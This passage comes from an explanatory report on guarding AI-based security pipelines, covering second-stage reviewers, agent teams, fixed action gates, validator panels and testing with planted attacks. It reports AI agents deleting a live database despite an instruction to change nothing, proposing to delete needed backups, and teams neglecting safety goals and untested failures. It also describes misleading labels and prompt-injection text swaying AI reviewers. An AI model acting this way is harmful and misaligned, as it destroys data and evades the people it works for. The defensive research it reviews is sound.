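Ideally, the second stage should reach a view before it sees the first stage's verdict. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues attached labels such as "marked SAFE" to code, as if an earlier analysis had produced them. The labels influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code, not how well they told vulnerable code from sound code. Alexopoulos and colleagues used misleading descriptions of code changes to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review pipelines. The evidence is mixed, however, since Thornton found that hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models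 in a test with 100 samples.

Reviewing decisions in a fresh context also seems to matter. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, models that reviewed their own decisions in the same conversation did more harm than good. They often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more. Four of the five basic methods also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. They should do the opposite if closing an alert ends the investigation.

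Citations make a second reading quicker. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a design for money-laundering alerts, requires every paragraph of a report to cite numbered evidence and to list contradicting or missing evidence separately. A program then checks that each cited item exists, although it can't tell whether the item supports the conclusion. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) scores reviews of code changes on the verdict, the vulnerability named and the evidence given. A reviewer that blocks a bad change for the wrong reason gets only the verdict right, and a repair stage that relied on its diagnosis would fix the wrong thing.

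Re-reading the stored evidence takes time and exposes the second model to any text the attacker planted, which a summary might have dropped. It also assumes that the evidence is intact. If an earlier stage can alter the file, both models may see the same false version. An operator can guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file on arrival, before any model handles it.

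### Reviewers who leave the problem to someone else

A second reader helps only if it checks what it receives, and models working in teams often don't. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

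In one task, a manager agent and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two conflicting goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

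Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had recall 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

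Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer failures, and were less likely to fix the ones they did notice. Accounting for these behaviours removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so neither figure proves that they caused the gap.

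Paired reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager did not reliably help close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, sepsis task | Gain over the ordinary team, news task |
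|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 12 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 4 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 2 points |
| Shared safety document | 15 points | 5 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 9 points |

These are averages over five Claude models. Naming a lead alone had almost no effect on the news task, so the case for naming one is strongest when there is also a written statement of what the system must achieve.

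Many security pipelines divide work the same way. The router is responsible for the file type, the summary model for the summary, and the reviewer for the text it receives, but no stage is responsible for whether malware gets through. Adding a reviewing model may therefore provide much less protection than adding a second detector. The agents in these tests were also cooperative, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

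A safety lead that can rewrite every stage's work would be dangerous if an attacker took control of it. It might be safer to let the lead inspect everything and stop the pipeline, but not edit anything. This arrangement is untested, although an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command improved proposals in a separate consulting task with Opus 4.1.

### A fixed rule between proposal and action

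Some stages take actions, such as closing alerts, quarantining computers or changing code. A deterministic gate can check each action before it happens. The gate is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so the same facts always give the same result, and persuasive text cannot change it.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gate that treats a model's explanation as a set of claims to verify. The model fills in a form that states what it intends to do, to which resource, within what limits and under which policy. The server compares the form with its own records and the actual request. It denies the action if it finds a contradiction, sends it to a person for review if information is missing or uncertain, and permits it if everything matches and the risk is low or medium.

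Suppose an operator authorises a triage assistant to close up to 20 duplicate alerts. For numerical limits, the gate requires

amount requested ≤ amount declared ≤ amount authorised.

If the assistant declares 15 and tries to close 12, the gate allows the request. If it declares 15 and tries to close 18, or declares 200, the gate denies the request. The gate then applies the strictest decision among its own and those of the ordinary permission checks, so a good explanation can never get a forbidden action approved.

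In 136 scenarios, the gate gave the specified answer every time and allowed none of 96 serious contradictions. A rule that required only a written justification would have allowed 62.5% of them. But Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its specification but doesn't show whether those rules stop attackers. In a test based on an outside benchmark, an existing rule that sends high-risk actions to review had already kept all 12 attacks from running, and the new gate changed "review" to "deny".

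The gate also worked in front of a real software interface, but every request it let through ended as a draft. The next step, in which a person approves the draft and the gate checks the facts again before acting, exists only as a design. Four models filling in the form produced the expected result on 71 of 96 first attempts and on 66 of 96 after automatic feedback. A badly completed form usually wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't weaken security.

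The scheme works only if the server's records, identity checks and code are sound and no route bypasses the gate. Even then, it can establish that an assistant is allowed to close an alert, but not that the alert is harmless. It also can't help when a detector fails to flag a malicious file, because there is no proposed action to check.

### Several validators must agree

A fixed rule isn't enough to judge whether a permitted action is wise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space and proposes deleting a folder called "active", which it mistakenly believes contains backups in progress. The folder holds the only backups that could restore the database. Ordinary access rules would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete the folder.

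In this design, a panel of models first reviews the proposed change. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Each works in an isolated environment with read-only access to the proposed change, the proposer's evidence and a copy of the system's current state, and signs its vote cryptographically. The change goes ahead if the approvals, weighted by each model's confidence and past reliability, reach a threshold and no model in a critical role casts a confident veto. A separate gate checks the signatures and recalculates which models should have voted, which prevents a compromised stage from altering votes or choosing a panel more likely to approve the change.

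He and Yu built a prototype and tested it on synthetic changes to cloud systems:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). The main comparison, 18.5% against 0.3%, also favours the panel, because the "single agent" was the proposer checking its own work, and a separate reviewer might have done better. The copies in the third row were all of a small, fast model, so the model's weakness, as well as shared blind spots, may have contributed to their poor result.

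Other tests show more directly that variety helps. Removing the diversity requirement raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%, and replacing the specialist roles with generic ones raised them to 14.8%. In a simulation where the validators' errors were fully correlated, unsafe approvals were 8.4%.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. The new experiment used 48 programs written by AI agents, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting is therefore useful even when errors overlap, but validators built from related models provide less protection than their number suggests.

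He and Yu describe protections against a deliberately compromised validator and against text planted to sway the panel, but the prototype's safety tests included neither attack. They argue that nobody can bypass the vote as long as the gate, the signing keys and the list of validators are secure, but none of these measures guarantees a correct vote.

### Sending known attacks through the whole pipeline

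An operator can measure how much gets past all the stages together by planting known malicious items and counting how many the system labels harmless. This catches failures that tests of single stages miss, such as a refusal that the next program records as "nothing found".

Suppose 3 of 300 planted files pass. The estimated miss rate is 1%. For a share *p* measured on *n* items, the Wilson interval is

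[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. If 100 malicious files arrive each day, that means anything from one miss every three days to almost three a day. With 30 misses in 3,000 files, the interval would narrow to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

This interval accounts only for chance in which files the operator planted. It is valid only if those files are a random sample of the attacks the pipeline will face, and attackers don't choose their files at random. If one real attack in ten were of a new kind that the pipeline missed 60% of the time, and it missed 1% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, more than twice the interval's upper limit. Planting 300 variants of the same ten files would also make the interval misleadingly narrow.

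Planted items have to stay secret, because a compromised stage that recognised them could treat them correctly and pass everything else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends changing the set regularly. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses planted flaws with how often it misses flaws written by the model it normally reviews. If it missed 10% of the planted flaws and 25% of the model's, testing with planted flaws alone would greatly understate how often it misses flaws in its actual job.

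Tests of these defences can fail without anyone noticing. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark for defences that check an agent's actions before they run. The benchmark counted 43 scenarios as attacks, but in 39 of them the malicious text never reached the agent. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. Rescoring the same 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with the tool reduced the attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%.

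The benchmark also attributed task failures to defences when the real cause was a missing file, and it kept no records of individual runs that would have revealed these errors. Shaw's replacement doesn't run if an attack has no valid place in the test environment, and it saves every action. Under the old benchmark, 62.8% of attacks had appeared to succeed against Llama 3.1 8B. In the new one, none of 43 succeeded, although the model read the malicious text in 41 of them. Shaw warns that this doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacks were not adapted to it.

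Similar errors could make a malware pipeline look more accurate than it is. If 100 of the 300 planted files never entered the pipeline and the operator counted them as caught, the correct estimate of the miss rate would be 3 out of 200, or 1.5%, instead of 1%. A test with planted files should therefore confirm that each file entered the pipeline and record what every stage did with it.

In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one attack in 43 succeeded without any defence. Adding a second model as a judge did not stop that attack, and the number of failed legitimate tasks rose from four to six out of 52. One defence that limited the available tools stopped it, but a difference of one attack is too small to show that this defence is better.

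### Where the extra checks are worth their cost

Every added check takes time and raises false alarms. He and Yu's largest panel, with seven validators, took a median of 4.1 seconds and cost about eight cents per decision, or about $800 a day for 10,000 decisions. SLIFER's results showed that holding back everything doubtful is also impractical.

A good defence is to reserve the most demanding checks for actions that nobody can undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion. Blocking a network address for an hour can be automatic if the block expires by itself, but changing login code should wait for approval. The paper cites an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. A stored copy made it possible to recover the data.

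He and Yu's design does this by using two, four or seven validators, depending on risk. An irreversible action gets a high risk score even if it affects little else, and missing information raises the score further. With a base risk of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 at full weight, the score becomes 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. Uncertainty therefore leads to more scrutiny, whereas in many of the pipelines described earlier it is lost between stages. If only 5% of 10,000 daily decisions needed the largest panel, its cost would fall from $800 to $40 a day.

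A decision that ends human attention to an alert should count as irreversible, at least when the alert is serious. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but only if something prompts them to look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers ranking alerts and removing duplicates safe enough to automate fully, since neither changes the company's systems. But ranking a real attack last in a queue that analysts never finish has the same effect as closing it.

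An operator can have people check a random sample of the many minor closures that remain. If 2% of these closures were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one mistake about 64% of the time, and a sample of 150 would about 95% of the time.
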